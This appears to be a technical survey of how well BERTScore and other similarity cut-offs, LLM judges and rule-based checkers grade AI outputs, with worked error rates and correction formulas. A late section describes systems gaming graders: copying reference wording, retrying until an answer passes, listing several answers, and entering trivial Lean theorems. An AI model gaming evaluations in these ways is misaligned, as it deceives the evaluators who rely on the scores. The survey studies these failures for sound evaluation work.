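BERTScore did much better in a test on news sentences. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Semantic Equivalence with Abstract Meaning Representation*, Wein, Wang and Schneider (2022) used 301 Spanish-English sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning exactly equivalent. The researchers compared multilingual BERTScore with their own method, which turns each sentence into a graph of its concepts and their relations, called an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), and measures how well the graphs match.

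| | BERTScore | AMR |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 0.57–0.87 | 0.11–0.98 |
| Correlation with ratings, all pairs | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Average rating above 0.8 | 4.89 | 4.98 |
| Average rating above 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.86 |
| Correlation above 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Correlation in the top 20 | −0.002 | 0.41 |

A BERTScore cut-off of 0.8 worked well here, in that people rated the accepted pairs almost fully equivalent on average. Lowering it to 0.7 cut the average rating by more than a point, to 3.8. Pairs scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 must average even less, because the 3.8 also includes the pairs above 0.8. A cut-off of 0.9 would have rejected every pair in the dataset, including the perfect translations. The averages don't show how many equivalent pairs scored below 0.8 and would be wrongly rejected at that cut-off.

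The missing correlation among the top 20 pairs looks alarming, but it may have a statistical explanation. When a study keeps only the pairs with the highest scores, the scores vary less, and the correlation falls even if the underlying relation is unchanged. If r is the correlation among all pairs and k is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread in the whole set, the expected correlation in the group is

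r·k / √(1 − r² + r²·k²)

If the 301 scores were spread evenly over their range, k for the top 20 would be about 0.07 and, with r = 0.86, the expected correlation would be only 0.11. If the scores thinned out towards the top, as in a normal distribution, k would be about 0.39 and the expected correlation about 0.55. The formula also assumes that ratings can keep rising with scores, but ratings stop at 5 and the pairs scoring above 0.8 already average 4.89. This leaves little variation to predict, which would lower the correlation further.

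With a sample of only 20, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.44 to 0.44. The interval for AMR's 0.41 runs from −0.04 to 0.72, so the two results are not clearly different. The restricted range and small sample are probably enough to explain the missing correlation. There is no evidence here that BERTScore can separate an excellent match from a perfect one, though this doesn't prove that it is uninformative at the top of its range.

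The test was also easier than most grading tasks. The ratings ranged from unrelated to equivalent, and sentences in two languages share few words, so a wrong sentence could hardly score well by sharing words with the reference.

### Legal simplifications

*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) tested BERTScore on French-language insurance contracts from Quebec, where small changes of wording matter. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" might satisfy an ordinary reader, but Quebec's law counts a bicycle as a vehicle and not as an automobile. GPT-4 simplified 297 passages from the contracts, and five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification kept the legal meaning.

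BERTScore was higher than the average human rating in 74 of the 90 test pairs (82.22%). That figure depends heavily on the researchers' decision to multiply BERTScore by ten to match the human scale. This turned a score of 0.85 into 8.5 out of 10, although unrelated texts can score close to 0.85. Rescaling the scores first would have lowered them and probably made the percentage much smaller.

The correlation of 0.46 is better evidence, because multiplying scores by ten doesn't affect it. BERTScore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. The correlation may be low partly because the researchers ran an English model on French text. The students also disagreed a lot, with agreement of only 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the ratings did contain some signal, since a model that the researchers trained on them reached a correlation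 of 0.74 on unseen pairs.

In a second version of the test, the researchers added pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones, which made up about two thirds of the enlarged set. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94, although it was no better at judging simplifications than before. The correlation rose because the added pairs widened the range of similarity, which is the reverse of the restricted-range effect. A study can report a very high correlation because its dataset contains many easy pairs, so anyone writing a grader should look for results on pairs as hard as those it will have to score.

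The typical error on the 10-point scale grew at the same time, from 3.61 to 5.09. By a rough calculation, the unrelated sentences must have scored about 8 out of 10 to cause that increase. On this scale, a cut-off of 0.8 would accept many pairs of unrelated legal sentences.

### User stories with different meanings

A user story is a one-sentence description of what someone wants from a piece of software. In *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025) tried BERTScore as a way to compare generated stories with references, testing it with three language models on 60 pairs. Twenty pairs had the same meaning and differed by a word or two, 20 were paraphrases with about half of the words changed, and 20 had different meanings.

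| Model behind BERTScore | Small change, same meaning | Paraphrase | Different meaning | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99 | 96 | 81 | 15 |
| DeBERTa-large | 97 | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| BERT-base | 97 | 85 | 60 | 25 |

Pairs with different meanings still averaged 81 and 84 out of 100 on the two larger models. The researchers concluded that these models are poor at distinguishing different meanings from equivalent ones, and chose BERT-base instead.

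The averages don't support that conclusion for RoBERTa-large. Unrelated English sentences score about 83 on this model, so the different-meaning pairs' average of 81 is as low as one could expect. On the rescaled version of BERTScore, those pairs would average about −0.12 and the paraphrases about 0.76, which is a wide gap. Whether a cut-off between them would work depends on how much scores vary within each group, which the averages don't show. The 6-point gap on DeBERTa-large is more worrying because it leaves little room for variation.

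A cut-off doesn't carry over from one model to another, as in the earlier comparison of languages. The typical paraphrase would pass a cut-off of 90 with RoBERTa-large but fail it with BERT-base.

Also, none of the test's three groups consists of pairs with nearly the same wording but different meanings, which give BERTScore the most trouble. In one of the different-meaning pairs, for example, "encrypted storage for document security" became "compression for storage reduction", which changes most of the words along with the meaning.

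### Negation, numbers and names

Several studies have tested BERTScore on sentences that differ from a correct one in a single decisive detail. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, review the work on negation. In one small test of 20 sentence pairs, BERTScore and a related measure stayed high when one sentence negated the other. Another study added errors to sentences step by step. For most types of error, scores fell as the damage increased, but they stayed relatively high for negated sentences.

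The cause is probably the language models that supply the vectors. Anschütz and colleagues describe an experiment in which BERT had to fill in a missing category word in statements with and without "not". It gave the word that fits the positive statement in both cases.

BERTScore can also give high scores to translations that reverse the meaning of a word. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) tested translations in which an error changed the sentiment, for example by turning a word into its opposite. Translations with one such critical error still averaged 0.85. In real translations from Arabic and Spanish, critical sentiment errors lowered the average score by only 8 points.

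A wrong number can even raise BERTScore. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) gives an example in which changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" increased it by 0.28%. The example came from a search for changes that BERTScore fails to penalise, so it shows that such errors exist but not how common they are. Even rare errors of this kind may matter when BERTScore is used as a training reward, because training also searches for high-scoring outputs.

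Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, covered these errors more systematically. They made about 31,000 examples, with 35 types of change, by adding exactly one mistake to a machine translation into English each time. One mistake changed "recommended" to "didn't recommend" in a sentence about a committee calling for a resignation, and another replaced the television presenter Stephen Colbert with John Oliver. A metric passed if it scored the altered translation lower than the original, with a separate human translation as the reference.

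Karpinska and colleagues tested 14 metrics and found that those based on language models did much better than those that count shared words. BERTScore was sensitive to words left untranslated but relatively insensitive to a wrong gender. Some metrics distinguished poorly between minor faults, such as a missing full stop or a repeated word, and serious ones, such as a wrong number.

Passing this kind of test is easier than grading with a cut-off. The metric only has to score the altered translation slightly lower than the same translation without the mistake. For a cut-off to work, the drop must also be larger than the normal differences between the scores of correct texts, and those are large. Hanna and Bojar, whose results on corrected machine translations appeared earlier, also compared correct translations with each other in a second German–English dataset. These pairs had an average rescaled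 score of 0.815, against 0.587 in the first dataset, a difference large enough to hide a mistake that lowers the score by 0.05.

In the second dataset, BERTScore rated a correct translation above all the incorrect ones in 75.5% of cases. Most examples had two incorrect translations, so guessing would succeed only about 38% of the time. BLEU succeeded 36.2% of the time. BERTScore did well on ambiguous words (100%) and on names and technical terms (85.7%), where a mistake usually replaces a whole content word, but badly on punctuation (40%) and function words such as prepositions (42.9%). Some of these categories contain only a handful of examples. The result for names is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the hardest case for a grader, in which the wrong name is a plausible alternative in an otherwise identical sentence.

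BERTScore can also underrate good writing. In a small English–Russian study, *A new approach to calculating BERTScore for automatic assessment of translation quality* (2022), a machine translation of one sentence scored higher than human translations of it. People tended to prefer the human versions for their freer paraphrasing, which also lowered those versions' BERTScore.

### Where cut-offs work tolerably and where they fail

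How well a BERTScore cut-off agrees with human judgements depends mostly on how the wrong texts differ from the reference. A cut-off chosen for the right model and language can filter out texts that are mostly about something else, but no cut-off will separate correct paraphrases from texts that repeat the reference's wording and change one fact.

Answer length also affects agreement with human judgements. A word missing from a very short answer may be harmless or decisive, depending on the question, and correct additional detail in a long answer lowers the score.

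| Texts to compare | Best evidence | How well a cut-off works |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences ranging from unrelated to equivalent | Average rating of 4.89 out of 5 above 0.8 | Tolerably, though false rejections are unknown |
| User stories that differ in both wording and meaning | Averages of 96 and 81 on RoBERTa-large | Probably tolerably on that model |
| Ordinary pairs of similar questions | AUC of 0.761 | Poorly, with about 31% of each group misjudged |
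| Sentences with swapped words | AUC of 0.685 | Poorly, with about 37% of each group misjudged |
| Short answers to factual questions | 70.9% agreement with people after tuning | Worse than counting shared words |
| Long answers from chatbots | 18% to 30% of correct answers rejected, 43% to 52% of wrong ones accepted | Poorly |
| Legal simplifications | Correlation of 0.46 with law students' ratings | Poorly, though the test used an English model on French text |
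| Sentences with a changed number or an added "not" | Scores stay high, and one wrong number raised the score | Not at all if the rest of the wording is the same |

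## How are text cut-offs chosen, and how should one be checked?

Published cut-offs for text similarity range from 0.1 to 1.0, and some rest on much better evidence than others. None is safe to copy into a new grader, but an author can test a candidate cut-off on a few hundred hand-labelled pairs.

### Cut-offs in use

In *CTBench*, Neehal, Debopadhaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can list the patient characteristics, such as age and weight, that a clinical trial should record at the start. They tried cut-offs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for matching a model's list with the published one. They recommended 0.7 after reviewing examples and consulting experts, but gave no error rates for any of the four.

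CTBench describes its measure as a variation of BERTScore and uses that name in its results, but the two work differently. Standard BERTScore compares texts token by token, whereas CTBench turns each whole feature name into one vector, using a model trained on clinical trials, and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of names. It accepts the most similar pair, removes both names from the lists and repeats until no remaining pair reaches the cut-off.

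In one diabetes trial, three people each found the same nine matches. The program found seven of them at cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.8 and 0.9 it found only the six pairs with identical names and missed the match between "Male" and "Sex". It missed the match between "FBG" and "Fasting plasma glucose" at every cut-off, so no cut-off in this range would have fixed that error.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had firmer grounds for a BERTScore cut-off of 0.8 in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They were comparing methods that estimate how unsure a model is of its answers, and needed to know which answers were correct. Four people judged each of 450 answers to factual questions, and a cut-off of 0.8 agreed best with their judgements. The researchers used the same answers to choose the cut-off and to measure its agreement, so the measured agreement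 is probably a little too high.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, compared the steps of a model's medical reasoning with the steps in a clinical guideline. For outputs from seven models, people judged whether the closest output step matched each guideline step. The researchers then calculated the F1 score of the checker's verdicts at a range of cut-offs. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted matches that are right, with recall, the share of right matches that the checker accepts. They chose cut-offs where F1 was high and stable: 0.2 for BERTScore, and 0.7 and 0.9 for two LLM judges.

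*20min-XD* (2025) describes a similar search for a cut-off to pair German and French news articles from Switzerland. The best value was 46 out of 100, but according to the paper, the labelled set was small enough for noise to affect the results.

| Source | What the score compares | Cut-off | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neehal and colleagues | Whole feature names, as single vectors | 0.7 | Examples and expert advice |
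| Santilli and colleagues | Short answers, by BERTScore | 0.8 | Best agreement with raters on 450 answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Reasoning steps, by BERTScore | 0.2 | High, stable F1 against human labels |
| Chen and colleagues | Reasoning steps, rated by GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.7 | Same |
| Chen and colleagues | Reasoning steps, rated by Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | Same |
| *20min-XD* | News articles, as vectors | 46 out of 100 | Best F1 on 87 German and 70 French articles |

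### Why a cut-off does not transfer

The scale explains part of the spread. A raw BERTScore of 0.8 from the default English model is below the average for unrelated sentences, so a cut-off of 0.8 makes sense only for rescaled scores or another model. Chen and colleagues' scores are low enough that they were probably rescaled too. If both studies used rescaled scores from the default English model, the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 would correspond to raw scores of about 0.865 and 0.966.

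One of the two LLM judges was more generous, so they needed different cut-offs even though both rated the same steps from 1 to 5 under the same written criteria. The graders were not interchangeable even with separate cut-offs. Chen and colleagues measured the share of guideline steps that each model reproduced in the right order while questioning a simulated patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45% with either LLM judge and 62% with BERTScore. BERTScore ranked it first of 16 models, while both judges ranked Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model, first.

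Santilli and colleagues found that the best cut-off also varied between sets of questions and depended heavily on answer length. With a badly chosen cut-off, some measures classified nearly every answer the same way.

Even for the same score and type of text, the cut-off with the highest F1 depends on how many of the outputs are correct. The table compares two hypothetical cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | F1 if 50% are correct | F1 if 10% are correct |
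|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Stricter | 70% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A search on a balanced sample would pick the looser cut-off, and a search on a weak system's outputs would pick the stricter one, even though each cut-off has the same error rates in both cases.

### A procedure for choosing one

An author should start by collecting outputs from the kinds of system that the checker will grade and having people label whether each one is equivalent to its reference. The sample needs plausible wrong answers, such as ones with a changed number or name, not just easy pairs of unrelated texts.

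Written instructions help the labellers apply the same standard. Santilli and colleagues told their labellers to compare each answer with the reference in the context of the question and to ignore their own knowledge of the subject. Extra detail was acceptable unless it contradicted the reference.

The sample needs enough correct outputs and enough wrong ones, because each error rate is measured on only one of these groups. A measured false-acceptance rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 wrong outputs, and about 18 points with 20.

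The author can then calculate both error rates at every candidate cut-off and choose one based on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose 500 of 1,000 outputs are correct. A loose cut-off accepts 97% of the correct outputs and 45% of the wrong ones, a middle one accepts 90% and 20%, and a strict one accepts 70% and 5%.

| Cut-off | False rejections | False acceptances | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a false acceptance costs 5 | Cost if a false rejection costs 5 |
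|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 15 | 225 | 240 | 1,140 | **300** |
| Middle | 50 | 100 | **150** | 550 | 350 |
| Strict | 150 | 25 | 175 | **275** | 775 |

Each cut-off makes the least harmful errors in one of the three cases. A strict cut-off suits a training reward, because a model can learn to repeat any wrong output that passes. A loose cut-off suits a first filter before human review, because the reviewer will catch outputs that were wrongly accepted but will never see those that were wrongly rejected.

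Medical testing has the same trade-off. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends a cut-off that misses few cases when a disease is dangerous or grows quickly, and one that gives few false alarms when the treatment is risky. *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* warns that a formula for the "optimal" cut-off can be mathematically valid but still questionable without a strong justification. Maximising F1 is one such formula, because it builds in a trade-off the author may not want.

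The next step is to test the chosen cut-off on labelled pairs that were not used to choose it. A search over many cut-offs favours one that happens to fit the sample, so its error rates on that sample tend to be too low. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this bias by drawing simulated studies from a large database. Choosing the cut-off from a study of 100 people overstated the share of depressed people detected by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The overstatement fell to 4.9 points with 200 people, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. If several systems answered the same question, all their answers should go into the same half of the data, or the test will not be independent.

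Finally, the author should report how the results change with the cut-off. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) does this for a task in which models extract what two texts share and where they differ. Its checker uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both of the texts it compares. Raising the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.90 lowered the scores of two models by 2.7 to 5.7 points, but the same model stayed ahead in each of the four categories.

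That result supports the paper's ranking of the two models, but not comparisons between papers with different cut-offs. On shared content, Gemma-4-31B led a fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B by 1 to 2 points at each cut-off. If one paper had tested Gemma at 0.75 and another had tested Qwen at 0.60, Qwen would have appeared to lead by 1.7 points.

### When the best cut-off is still poor

Searching carefully for a cut-off doesn't help if the score barely separates right outputs from wrong ones. In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate mathematical theorems and their proofs into code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended theorem. Two mathematicians judged the 242 outputs that Lean accepted from six systems and found that only 43 (17.8%) stated the right theorem.

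The researchers then looked for the best cut-off on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. For the two systems with the most correct outputs, F1 peaked at 0.436 with a cut-off of 0.05 and at 0.427 with a cut-off of 0.1. Accepting every output would have scored 0.353 and 0.322, so even the best cut-offs improved F1 only a little. A logical check of whether the generated theorem and the intended one imply each other scored 0.941 and 0.973.

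BLEU's results across all six systems imply that, at a cut-off of 0.1, it accepted 29 of the 43 correct outputs and 95 of the 199 wrong ones. It agreed with the mathematicians on 55% of the outputs, but rejecting every output would have given 82% agreement. An author should therefore check how often the cut-off accepts wrong outputs and how often it rejects correct ones, not only overall agreement.

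BLEU still ranked whole systems well, as BERTScore did with translations. BLEU's rank correlation with the mathematicians' order of the six systems was 0.90.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

A checker's errors also distort the pass rate it reports. Suppose that a cut-off accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones.

| True share correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Reported pass rate |
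|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 45% | 10% | 55% |
| 90% | 81% | 2% | 83% |

The weak system looks almost three times as good as it is, and the strong one looks worse than it is. The gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 56.

If a is the false-acceptance rate, r the false-rejection rate and θ the true share of correct outputs, the reported pass rate p is

p = (1 − r)·θ + a·(1 − θ)

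Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

In the first row, this gives (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.10, the correct value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula for LLM judges, but it applies to any checker that returns pass or fail. They also show that the reported rate is too high when θ is below a/(a + r), which is 67% in this example, and too low when θ is above it.

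The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because a and r are themselves estimates. If n is the number of graded outputs, and the labelled sample has m₀ wrong outputs and m₁ correct ones, the variance of θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ²·r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − a − r)²

Suppose 550 of 1,000 outputs pass, and the checker's error rates come from 100 labelled outputs of each kind. The corrected rate is 50%, with a margin of about 8 points. Ignoring the checker's errors would give 55% with a margin of 3 points, a range that excludes 50%.

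The formula also helps plan the labelling. If few outputs are correct, the term with m₀ dominates, so most of the labelled outputs should be wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten of each kind, then using the rough error rates to decide how many more of each to label.

The correction becomes unreliable when a + r is close to 1, because the checker then accepts correct and wrong outputs almost equally often and the formula divides by almost zero. For BLEU in the Lean study, 1 − a − r is about 0.2, so a one-point error in the reported pass rate becomes an error of about five points in the corrected rate. If p is below a, the formula gives a negative share. Rounding that up to zero is reasonable when sampling error could explain it, but a clearly negative result means the error rates don't apply to these outputs.

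A correction can also fail less visibly when it uses error rates from a different system. In the EVOUNA data on factual questions, described earlier, the BERTScore cut-off accepted 62% of FiD's wrong answers and rejected 8% of its correct ones. Bing Chat's reported pass rate was 64.8%. Correcting it with FiD's error rates gives about 9%, while using Bing Chat's own error rates gives about 81%. People judged 79.9% of Bing Chat's answers correct.

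Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an LLM judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

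Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the share of correct outputs in a labelled sample from the same model. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the checker's pass rates on all outputs and on the labelled ones. The multiple shrinks as the checker gets worse, so with a useless checker the estimate relies on the human labels alone. PPI++ put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the error rates for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between systems.

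Authors can't always check that the error rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that identified similar points in different reviews of the same paper. The judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The labelled sample had no pairs from two human reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that using the same error rates for them is an untested assumption. The false-acceptance rate of about 3% is also based on only three errors. If the judge labelled 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be 2%, and it could easily be zero.

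Errors that depend on the output can also change a ranking. Santilli and colleagues scored each uncertainty method by its AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. They show that random grading errors move every method's AUC towards 0.5 but leave the expected order unchanged. With the error rates in the example above and half of the answers correct, random errors would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.71.

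But several graders in the tests favoured short answers, and some uncertainty methods also treat short answers as more certain, so those methods looked better than they were. Using only an answer's length to measure its uncertainty did well under graders based on shared words or vectors, but came last under LLM judges.

Even a perfect correction applies only to the total. It doesn't show which accepted outputs are wrong, so it doesn't help with a training reward, which depends on the grade given to each output.

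### Outputs near the cut-off

A cut-off turns a small difference in score into opposite verdicts. Suppose a model words its answer differently on each run, and the scores average 0.905 with a standard deviation of 0.01. At a cut-off of 0.90, the answer passes 69% of the time, and two runs get different verdicts 43% of the time.

These flips have little effect on the overall pass rate. If 50 of 500 outputs behave this way, they add a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points. But a developer who compares two versions of a system question by question will see about 21 verdicts change for reasons unrelated to any difference between the versions.

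LLM judges add variation because they can rate the same text differently each time. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged five ratings for each pair of steps. Averaging reduces the variation, but a single rating can still decide whether some pairs pass. If 1 to 5 maps evenly onto 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.9 requires an average rating of at least 4.6. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 would pass, but changing one 5 to a 4 would make the pair fail.

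An author can also set two cut-offs, accepting outputs above the higher one, rejecting those below the lower one and sending the rest to a person. The share sent to a person is worth reporting because it shows how many verdicts are fragile. Neither averaging nor human review of close cases will catch a wrong answer that scores well above the cut-off.

### Systems tuned to pass

Measured error rates describe outputs from systems that had not yet been optimised for the checker. Suppose developers tune a system against the cut-off in the example above. It still gets 50% of its answers right, but its wrong answers now copy more of the reference's typical wording, and the checker accepts 50% of them instead of 20%. The reported pass rate rises from 55% to 70%. Corrected with the old error rates, it rises from 50% to 71%, so the correction makes the false improvement look larger.

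Retries have a similar effect even without training. If a system can submit answers until one passes, and each wrong answer has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five wrong answers will pass.

ROUGE-L recall measures only how much of the reference appears in the output. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model can therefore score well by giving several answers, one of which is correct.

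Han and colleagues saw a related problem when they used an early version of their benchmark in a public contest. Many low-scoring entries replaced the theorem with a trivial statement that Lean accepts. On average, 61.6% of a team's entries compiled, but the average score on the logical checks was 11.1%, even with partial credit. None of the top five teams by compile rate was in the top five by that score.

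Han and colleagues keep their logical checks hidden so that developers can't optimise for them directly. A similarity cut-off is harder to protect, because anyone who can guess the measure can compute it on their own references. The author can instead label a fresh sample of accepted outputs after each round of tuning. In the example above, the share of accepted outputs that were correct fell from 82% before tuning to 64% afterwards. Labelling 100 new outputs would probably reveal a drop of that size.

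## What can replace a similarity cut-off?

Suppose the reference is "The trial enrolled 120 patients" and the output is "The trial enrolled 125 patients". Only the number differs, so the pair gets a high BERTScore although the output is wrong. Other methods test more directly whether the answer is right. A small trained classifier or an LLM judge can check whether the output gives the same answer as the reference. An implication test checks whether each sentence follows from the other, and a program can extract the two numbers and compare them. These methods usually handle such a pair better than BERTScore, but they still have thresholds and make errors.

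### A small model trained on labelled pairs

Bulian and colleagues' classifier, trained on human verdicts, agreed with people far more often than BERTScore did. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a newer classifier on about a million examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a language model's response and a label of correct or incorrect. The questions came from multiple-choice tests, reading passages and mathematics problems.

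A larger language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, supplied the labels. Eleven people checked a sample, and their 3,212 verdicts matched the labels 97.5% of the time. The classifier has 210 million parameters and returns the probability that a response is correct, with 0.5 as the passing threshold.

The table shows each checker's agreement with Nemotron's labels. Pattern matching here means finding the words "Final answer:" and comparing what follows with the reference. The averages for the two LLM judges are calculated from their results on individual tasks.

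| Type of question | Pattern matching | BERT-as-a-Judge | Qwen-3 14B as judge | Gemma-3 12B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| Reading passages | 73.0% | 89.2% | 84.5% | 88.3% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.5% |

The classifier roughly matches judges that are about 60 times larger. Its agreement with people would be about two points lower than these figures after the paper's correction for label errors. It also had an advantage over the other judges because it learned from the same model that supplied the test labels, which may explain part of its lead on reading passages.

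With a cut-off of 0.5, BLEURT, a learned similarity score, agreed with only 15.1% of the labels on one set of science questions. A checker that rejected every answer would get the same result.

BERT-as-a-Judge takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor, so a million answers would take about 56 hours. Training took 20 GPU hours, but two GPU hours and a tenth of the data were enough for multiple choice and mathematics. Leaving out the question lowered accuracy on reading passages from 89.2% to 84.2% but hardly affected it on multiple choice and mathematics. The tests mainly used English questions with definite answers, so the results may not extend to summaries or translations.

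### LLM judges with a reference answer

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference and the output, then labels the output correct or incorrect. The reference makes the task much easier, because the judge has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even a 4-billion-parameter judge with a reference agreed with human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other.

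In recent measurements, how often judges agree with people varies with the material. Nemotron's 97.5% is at the high end. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, the judge matched human verdicts on 92.67% of 300 answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers legal questions, agreement was 88.3%. That judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted 3% of the wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference.

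Other judges are too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on mathematics problems in which an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

People sometimes disagree too. For *PEDANTS* (2024), two people labelled each of 6,626 pairs of short answers that were not exact matches, and they disagreed on 12.1%. A judge that agrees with one person on 88% of such pairs may therefore be about as good as a second person.

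Some tasks have no single reference answer, only a rubric that describes what earns each score. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of using language models to grade such tasks. The simplest, one prompt containing the whole rubric, generally worked best. With GPT-4.1, the average difference from expert scores was 13% of the scale for school essays and 12% for biology answers, compared with 16% and 19% for groups of three non-experts. With differences between graders controlled for, GPT-4.1's advantage was significant on essays but not on biology.

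GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for about $0.19, while a non-expert took five hours and cost $300. But an error of 13% is roughly two thirds of a point on the essays' scale of 1 to 6. If the pass mark were 4, many essays near it could be wrongly passed or failed.

### Testing whether each text implies the other

Two statements are logically equivalent if each implies the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses this test to group answers with the same meaning, and reports accuracies of 92.7% and 95.3% in two checks. The test works best when it takes the question into account, as in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), because a bare name such as "Charles Darwin" is not a statement by itself.

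The strict test rejects correct answers that add detail. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions. One pair was "Charles Darwin." and a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859, a date the short answer doesn't imply. A classifier gave the pairs an average implication probability of 0.291 over the two directions. If the probabilities had been low only from the short answer to the long one, the average would have been about 0.5, so they must often have been low in the other direction too.

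A looser rule avoids many of these rejections. The judge in *BALAR* (2026) labels each direction as implication, contradiction or neutral, and the rule accepts a pair if at least one direction is an implication and neither is a contradiction. This allows answers to add correct detail, but it can also allow false detail. "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1839" implies the reference "Charles Darwin", which gives no date and so can't contradict the wrong year. The rule can also accept an answer that is too vague, such as "an English naturalist", because the reference implies it.

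### Extracting the facts and comparing them

When the answer depends on a number, date or name, a checker can extract that item and compare it exactly or within a numeric tolerance. This method rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can miss a correct one written differently. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) used a matching rule to find answers that repeated a particular false value. All 24 answers the rule flagged repeated the value, but it missed 10 others that also did, including some in which a fifth was written as "one-fifth" or "20 percent".

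Gupta and Joshi report the same pattern for rule-based mathematics checkers. At least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

Rules and a language model can make up for each other's weaknesses. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) uses rules that return correct, incorrect or no verdict, and sends the undecided answers to GPT-5.4 Mini. For example, one rule accepts "6.79" for a reference of "6.79Nm" if the question asks for newton metres, but gives no verdict if the output contains several possible final numbers. The rules decided 32% of the answers in four benchmarks, and all of those verdicts agreed with the benchmarks' labels. Adding the rules raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1%. Exact matching alone reached 57.4%.

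Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had less success with a similar combination. They used their classifier only when pattern matching couldn't find a final answer. This raised accuracy on reading passages from 73.0% to 75.2%, far below the classifier's 89.2%. Pattern matching usually found an answer but compared it badly, so most of the errors never reached the classifier. A rule that takes little compute should go first only if it returns no verdict in unclear cases.

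### The methods on one changed number

The table shows the verdict each method should give on the pair about the trial and on a correct paraphrase, "One hundred and twenty people joined the trial". The paraphrase is needed because a checker that rejected everything would get the first pair right. The verdicts are expected results, not measured ones.

| Method | "125 patients" (wrong) | Paraphrase (correct) |
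|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, rescaled cut-off of 0.8 | Probably accepts, at about 0.85 or higher | May reject, because most words differ |
| Small trained classifier | Should reject | Should accept if its training data had similar answers |
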